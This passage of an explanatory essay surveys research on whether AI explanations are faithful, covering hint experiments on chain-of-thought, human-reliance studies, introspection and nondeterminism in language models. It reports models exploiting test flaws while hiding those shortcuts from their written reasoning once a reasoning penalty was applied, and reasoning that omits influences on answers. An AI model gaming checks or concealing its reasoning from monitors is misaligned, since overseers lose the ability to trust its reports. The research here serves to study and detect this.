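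The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here but 39% in Anthropic's experiment, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. A second automatic method gave an overall figure of 82.6% for the same answers. The test may also wrongly count some reasoning as unfaithful. If a model would have changed its answer on a second run even without the hint, leaving the hint out of its reasoning was correct.

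When a language model mentions a hint that influenced its answer, it usually does so only in its reasoning, so an applicant who received only the final answer would not see it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither.

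### Cues that arrive with the documents

An agency's model may look up a claimant's emails or records itself instead of getting everything in one message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this affects what the reasoning reveals. They asked 15 models for opinions, for example on a county's vote about resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's politics or other preferences, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. The evidence either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from something like a browsing history.

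They then measured how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If a model follows the preference in 50 of 100 answers and its reasoning mentions this in 20 of those 50, the share of all answers that follow the preference without disclosing it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The calculation includes how often the model follows the preference because a model that rarely does so has little to disclose.

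All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. Unrecorded influence was 0.03 to 0.21 higher when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a message. The models could mostly read the evidence, since the 11 that Gema and colleagues checked identified the preference correctly over 80% of the time.

Asking models to be more open did not reliably help. An instruction to name the source of every relevant fact and state how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap in openness between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the messages. An agency therefore can't assume a model will disclose what influenced its answer just because it is instructed to.

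### Whether leaving something out makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network's calculation involves so many quantities at once that any readable account must omit most of them. Reasoning that omits the hint might still accurately describe other factors that influenced the answer.

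Researchers planted hints for several small models. In at least 80% of the answers that the hints influenced, the model's reasoning did not mention them. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of the experiments, and up to 60% of the time for one model. They also altered models to make them unlearn single steps of the reasoning. For one model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

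Another of their experiments separated two routes by which a hint can act. They took the reasoning a model had written after seeing a hint and attached it to the original question, without the hint. If c is the ordinary reasoning and c′ is the reasoning written under the hint, the effect that passes through the reasoning is

P(hinted answer | original question, c′) − P(hinted answer | original question, c)

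When the hint was a professor's opinion, this value was above zero for every small model on every set of questions. The written steps therefore contributed to the answers, even though they never mentioned the professor.

This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer, but it is less helpful to a reader who wants to know why the model reached that answer. In the lending example, the manager's note might lead the model to focus on the applicant's debts, and the paragraph about debts might then lead it to recommend refusal. The answer would depend on the reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava found, but the applicant would still not learn about the note. Being unable to contest the note matters more to her than whether the omission counts as incompleteness or unfaithfulness.

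Zaman and Srivastava also found that models often mentioned the hint when given repeated attempts. With 16 attempts per question, one model mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90% of questions. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its attempts could reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. They reply that if mentions were random, extra attempts should help similarly for every kind of hint, yet they hardly helped the small models when the hint was a tag or a visual mark. This suggests that the kind of hint matters, but an applicant who receives one explanation still can't know what the other fifteen would have mentioned.

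Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. There was preliminary evidence that a bias towards "yes" or "no" was responsible. The rate was as high as 13% for one model in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Those two models failed to mention most of the hints in Anthropic's test, so a model can do very well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another.

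### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Companies read models' written reasoning to catch shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in an automatic test instead of solving the problem. If companies penalise reasoning that reveals a shortcut, a model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it described a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results of the training run from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose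 by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair guide to how many the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and the number its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention fell from 89 to about 80, so someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

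Google avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal, according to passages of the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same caution applies to a lender, because training a model to write reasons that customers and regulators find acceptable might improve the reasons without changing the decisions.

### Comparing the explanation with the calculation

Hint experiments only detect influences that a researcher thought to plant. Looking inside the network can reveal how it reached an answer even when researchers have no particular influence in mind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for the network, whose parts respond to recognisable things such as "a number ending in 6", and traced which parts affected which others as it produced an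 answer. They then suppressed or strengthened those parts in the real network to check that the output changed as they expected from the trace.

In one of their examples, the network added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the total at somewhere in the low nineties, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens.

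The model had probably learned the school method from the many descriptions of it in its training text, and learned its own method separately, by being trained to produce correct sums. Nothing in that training made the description match the calculation. Like the shoppers who praised identical stockings, the model described a way someone would plausibly have reached the result.

Later work by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes a network that adds by solving several smaller problems at once. For 6 + 8, it separately computes that the answer is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4.

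Checking explanations in this way is much harder for a loan than for a sum. Researchers knew what a correct addition looks like and which quantities to search for, but a loan recommendation might depend on thousands of parts with no obvious names. The stand-in also approximates the real network, so it needs the same testing as any other post-hoc explanation. A partial trace could still be useful. If it showed that the manager's note strongly affected the recommendation, the lender could delete the note and run the model again.

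### Whether models have inside knowledge of themselves

A model might be able to describe some of its own states. People know whether they are hungry without watching how they behave, which philosophers call privileged access. A language model would have a similar kind of access if it could report facts about its own workings that an outsider could not infer from its behaviour.

Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model made better predictions. In one comparison, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. This suggests that Llama used information that the records did not contain, though it was still wrong about itself more than half the time.

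Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test. Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to the network while the model dealt with an unrelated request. He then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Lindsey counted a report only if the model seemed to recognise the concept before writing about it, because it could otherwise infer the concept from its own output.

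*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports the view that a model's reports about its internal state can be genuine. The experiment altered the network's internal state at different positions while keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports of whether and where this had happened depended on the alteration. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes a narrower claim, since content-agnostic introspection would let a model detect a change without identifying what had changed.

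Other experiments found no sign that models have inside knowledge of themselves. Siyuan Song and colleagues compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Some researchers had reported that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting is, because it relies on clues in the text that anybody could read.

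The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their own workings for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical. Some models explain their own internal activity better than other models can, but this may be only because a network already works with its own internal quantities, which another network would have to learn to translate.

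These results fall some way short of what a loan applicant needs. A model may detect a large disturbance that a researcher has added, yet be unable to report how much each fact in a file contributed to a recommendation. Even a model with some privileged access to its own workings would have to be shown to answer such questions accurately. The lender can also test the model directly, so it has less need for the model's own account.

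### Reasons that a reader can check

The model's explanation of 36 + 59 was unfaithful, because the model had reached 95 by a different method. The explanation is still a good reason to believe the answer, since anyone can add the digits and carry the one.

A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the model produced it. If each step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true even if the model started by guessing and worked backwards. A quoted passage can sometimes be checked in a similar way, as when an auditor counts the glucose meters in the evidence a model has quoted. On this view, people who want to rely on a language model should ask it for reasons they can check and not worry about how it reached its answer.

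Readers can miss errors in a model's reasoning, and a model can produce text that makes them harder to see. Conmy and colleagues found that models used subtly illogical steps to make speculative answers to hard mathematics problems look rigorously proved. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but no comparable check exists for an argument about whether somebody is a good credit risk.

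A quotation can show that a document contains something but not that the document lacks it, so an expert who receives the answer "Not satisfied" may have to read the whole file to confirm it. The model may also quote different passages from run to run, and even an accurate quotation doesn't show whether another page contradicts it.

Reasons for decisions about people are also rarely conclusive in the way a proof is. Suppose a model recommends refusing loans to women who owe $12,000 but approving men with the same debts and incomes. Each woman's notice truthfully gives her debts as the reason. She can check the figure, and most lenders would accept that large debts count against an applicant. But checking each case separately cannot reveal that the lender approves men with the same debts. The notice would also mislead her about how to get a loan if the model would refuse her even after she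 paid off the debts.

A defender of checkable reasons could answer that these problems arise only because the model's recommendation still settles the decision. The lender could instead use the model to find facts in the file, have a person verify them, and apply a published rule to the verified facts. If the rule is to refuse everyone who owes more than $10,000, the debt is the reason for the refusal, and the model's own explanation no longer matters. This is close to Leonelli's proposal and has a similar weak point. The person can verify the facts the model found, but might never learn of a fact in the applicant's favour that it missed.

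## Whether explanations help the people who use them

A loan officer who sees a model's recommendations but makes the final decision has to know when to follow the model and when to overrule it. Many researchers hope that explanations will help, but the officer could misread or ignore even a faithful one. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task and a model's recommendations, explain the recommendations to only some of them, and compare the results.

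### Too much reliance and too little

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's correct recommendations and overruling its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 applicants and is right about 80 of them. The table shows how a loan officer might respond.

| What the officer sees or does | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
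|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 64 | 8 | 76 |
| Explanations that make every recommendation more convincing | 70 | 14 | 76 |
| Explanations that reveal mistakes | 70 | 4 | 86 |
| Accepts everything without looking | 80 | 20 | 80 |

With the convincing explanations, the officer accepts 12 more recommendations, but half of those are wrong, so the decisions are no better. The officer may still feel that the explanations helped. Accepting every recommendation would have given better results than those in either of the first two rows.

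Explanations that only raise trust can improve decisions if the model is accurate enough. If the model were right about 95 applicants and the officer accepted the same proportions as before, the convincing explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from 79 to about 85. An experiment with a very accurate model can therefore make explanations look useful even if they don't help anyone notice a mistake.

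### Reading a formula and missing its mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether people do better with a model they can read. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but both versions gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment.

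People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model's estimates were more accurate than their own.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than people who could not, although the cause of the mistake was on their screen. The result was the same when 750 other people repeated the task with prices closer to the American average.

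This is probably because the weights distracted people from the apartment. In another experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who later saw the weights corrected the mistake better than people who saw them in the first two experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out the odd combination of rooms, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

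These experiments are awkward for advocates of interpretable models, but they don't refute them. The participants were members of the public judging one apartment after another, whereas the doctors who could read the asthma term in the pneumonia model were inspecting the model before anybody relied on it. The experiments suggest that a lender shouldn't expect its loan officers to catch a formula's mistakes just because the formula is printed beside each file.

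### Agreeing more with right and wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations had used models more accurate than the people they assisted. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone scored 87%.

One study recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which people and models were about equally good. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beers or books were favourable and to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%. When the words that LIME identified as most important were also highlighted, people scored 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%.

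Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer helped when the model was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes themselves and learned to be wary. Highlights chosen by a person did not do significantly better than LIME's on the reviews, so poor explanations from LIME were probably not the main problem.

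Language models produce a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with commercial systems and made half of them wrong. An explanation was a paragraph of supporting details, closer to a justification than to an account of how the model reached its answer.

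| What came with the answer | Agreement when the answer was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. People could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones: on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the justifications for right answers 5.52 and those for wrong answers 5.51.

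Links to sources worked better. They increased agreement with the model's right answers and reduced agreement with its wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

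Mistakes in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The answers date from 2024, and a newer model that contradicts itself less often would give readers fewer such warnings.

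### Clinicians with a biased model

Experts might be harder to mislead than people recruited online. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without a model and six with one. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the model's predictions.

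Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density, and a clinician who understood this should have disregarded the prediction. But the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians had lost (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study doesn't rule out a real benefit, though even 7.2 points would have been less than two-thirds of the loss.

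Heatmaps did help the researchers who found that X-ray models were recognising which hospital an image came from. They already suspected a shortcut and could examine many images and run further tests. A clinician with one patient and one heatmap has to work out what the highlighted area means and whether it is a poor basis for the prediction.

Two other medical experiments found that explanations added little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. A model's suggestions strongly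 influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with a model did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the model alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the model came with an explanation made no significant difference.

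Whether the person or the model was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. If so, explanations are least likely to prevent bad decisions on the tasks where people most need help.

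*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, slightly revises the result for explanations. It found that they improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the same support without them. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is about one more correct decision in every 100. The benefit was 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals.

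Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's figures and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People who got explanations without this feedback did worse than the better of person and model working alone by 0.31, while those who got both did better by 0.30, although the interval for the second estimate ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

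People plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations are warning signs. However, no study in the collection varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The figures also compare people using explanations with the better of person and model alone, not with people who had the same model without explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every case, and the participants outperformed both person and model alone, but they did just as well when they saw only the model's confidence. Loan officers would rarely get feedback that quickly.

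### When checking is cheap

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from five studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

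Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, because seeing whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because that was tedious to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

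This fits the results from Theta, since a reader can compare two population figures faster than they can research the question. It also suggests why many explanations fail. A path that reaches the exit of a maze without crossing a wall proves the answer is right, however the AI found it, but a list of feature attributions doesn't prove that an applicant will default. A loan officer who reads the list carefully still has to judge the whole file. The exception is an explanation that names a fact the officer can look up. If the list includes a past default, the officer can check in a minute whether it belongs to the applicant.

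### What researchers and practitioners check

Most researchers who publish new explanation methods at machine-learning conferences don't test them on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers and found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common and where Bansal and Kim published theirs.

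Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-six said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly, but 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and only four had run a user study. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement, and 10 because rigorous research supported it.

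People who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. The intensive-care doctors' reports of usefulness also did not reliably reflect what the explanations did. Still, 18 of the 34 survey respondents were using explanations to debug models, and experiments on people making one decision at a time provide little evidence about that use. Twenty wanted to increase trust, which explanations can do whether or not the model is reliable. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring how well people perform and recover from a model's errors, as well as how confident they feel.

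## Why the same question gets different answers from a language model

A loan officer who submits the same file to a language model twice may get two different recommendations, each with an explanation that fits it. The model's weights are the same both times, but most software deliberately chooses the model's words partly at random. The rest of the variation comes from how computers do the arithmetic, and it remains even without the random choice.

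### Random choice and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "approve" scores 2.0, "refuse" scores 1.5, and no other token is plausible. At a temperature of 1 the software writes "approve" 62% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 73% of the time. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score instead.

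Temperature has a large effect on how much a model's answers vary. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini gave a distinct text in about 24% of runs at temperature zero and in nearly every run at 0.7. Even 24% is far more variation than people expect from a setting meant to remove chance.

Fixing the random seed, the other obvious remedy, also works only if the computer calculates exactly the same scores each time. Suppose the software writes "approve" whenever a random number falls below that word's probability, and the seed always produces 0.620. The answer is "approve" if the probability is 0.622, but "refuse" if a slightly different calculation gives 0.619.

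### How rounding changes a word

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043:

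| Order | First step | Second step | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers first | 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043 | 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043, rounded up | 1.0078 |
| 1 added early | 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, rounded down to 1 | 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, rounded down | 1 |

A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and adding them in a different order slightly changes the final scores. This usually doesn't affect the text, because one token scores well above the others, but it matters when two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Given the same question on a different computer set-up, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the model wrote "know" on the first set-up and "have" on the second.

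Such flips are rare at any one step. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports them at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five models. But at a rate of 0.5%, the first flip would come after about 200 tokens on average, and many answers are longer than that.

One changed token can change the rest of the answer, because the model calculates each new token from all the earlier ones. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs hardly matched again.

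### The other requests in the batch

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between identical requests. A common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations in parallel and adds the results in whatever order they finish. Yuan and colleagues' paper includes a version of this explanation.

In September 2025, Horace He argued in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the order in which a GPU's parallel calculations finish is mostly not why a language model gives different answers to the same question. The routines that language models use to produce text generally don't add results in order of arrival. Although a GPU works in parallel, it can multiply the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and get exactly the same result every time.

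The batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together to save time, does change. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. Processing this request alone would leave some of the GPU's processing units idle, so the software splits the sum between two units and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, every unit has enough work, so one unit adds a + b + c + d from left to right. The two totals can differ in their last digits.

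The server may therefore be deterministic in a narrow sense, because the same requests in the same batches would give the same outputs. But a customer sends only one of those requests and cannot control how many other people are using the service at the time. He notes that servers without GPUs have the same problem.

To measure the effect, He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are true, as Queens is part of the city. At least 72 of the 80 texts must have shared the "Queens" wording and diverged later, so there were many more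 near-ties further on.

He then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. Because only the routines had changed, this is better evidence than the count of 80, which depends on the prompt and on how busy the server was.

Suzuki got a similar result with another model and much longer documents. When eight programs sent requests at once, the outputs varied for 58 of the 70 prompts with the ordinary routines and for none with batch-invariant routines.

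### Different machines

Moving a model to another machine can also change the order of addition. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives standard deviations across the set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP32 is a 32-bit format that rounds much more finely than BF16.

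| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length of answer, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, so an early flip has more text to affect. Their figures are also larger because the test is small, with each problem worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, no model's accuracy had a standard deviation above 1.6 points. The text of the answers still varied. In BF16, over 90% of the first model's answers differed between set-ups at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Average accuracy can therefore look stable while individual answers change.

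Different types of GPU can produce different answers, partly because software chooses different routines for each, and partly because their specialised multiplication units round in ways the manufacturer does not document. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also identifies a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt. When the tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed, and the resulting differences looked like a hardware fault. This accounted for apparent disagreement on up to 37.6% of prompts.

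### Changes behind the same name

A commercial provider can change its machines and software without telling customers. Anthropic says that the weights behind each of its model names are fixed, but that the surrounding system can change, including the software that routes requests, the safety filters and the code that samples words. These updates occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

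A customer can notice such changes only by testing on different days. Suzuki sent the same requests to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash five times on each of two days. Two outputs for the same request differed 1% to 9% of the time within a day, depending on the route and the day, and 18% to 52% of the time between days. This suggests that something changed overnight, though an outsider cannot tell what.

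Customers who buy access through an intermediary may also get answers from a different model than the one they requested. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick through the reseller OpenRouter. For four of them, the bill matched the token counts of a service running a different model, Gemma 4.

### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant routines remove the effect of batch size, but they are slower because they must always add numbers in the same order, and the fastest way to add them for one request is not the fastest way for 50. In He's speed test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

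Later estimates of the performance loss vary widely. Suzuki's test found an 18% slowdown, while Zhao and colleagues measured a drop of up to 74% in the amount of text a server could produce. The loss depends on the model, the hardware and how busy the server is, so a single percentage isn't very informative.

Making one user's answers deterministic can also slow the service for people who don't need determinism. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. If one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

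Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the slower, batch-invariant routines. Their system reads each prompt separately, then pads every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size while it writes the answers. Most ordinary routines add numbers in the same order whenever the batch size is the same, so the order no longer varies. The server produced 15% to 324% more text than it did with batch-invariant routines.

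None of this makes two types of GPU produce identical results. Using FP32 throughout nearly does, but it doubles the memory and time that a model needs. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast uses less memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. The remaining differences between GPUs are too small to change most words. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition and used only arithmetic that follows a published standard. In their tests, the layers that do most of the calculating gave identical results on three generations of GPU, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

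### Checking the fast output

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues named after programmers' favourite random seed, lets the server write quickly and corrects the result before the customer sees it. It works as follows:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recalculates those tokens in a block of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few, so the additions always happen in the same order.
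3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched one with the recalculated token, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the recalculation, so that rounding differences don't carry over, and continues writing.

The check is fairly quick because a model can process a block of existing tokens all at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. Only requests that need determinism are checked. In the example with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens a second, a loss of about 2%. When every request needed determinism, the server had to redo 11% of the tokens in the worst of eight workloads and under 2.5% in the others.

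Chu and colleagues reduce the checking further by recalculating only when the two highest scores are close. Two models needed checks at 15% and 19% of steps, and all the test outputs were still deterministic. A model that reasons at length had more near-ties and needed checks at about half its steps. The guarantee is weaker, because they chose the cut-off by testing, and the method would miss a flip between scores that are further apart.

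### A formal definition, and tests against it

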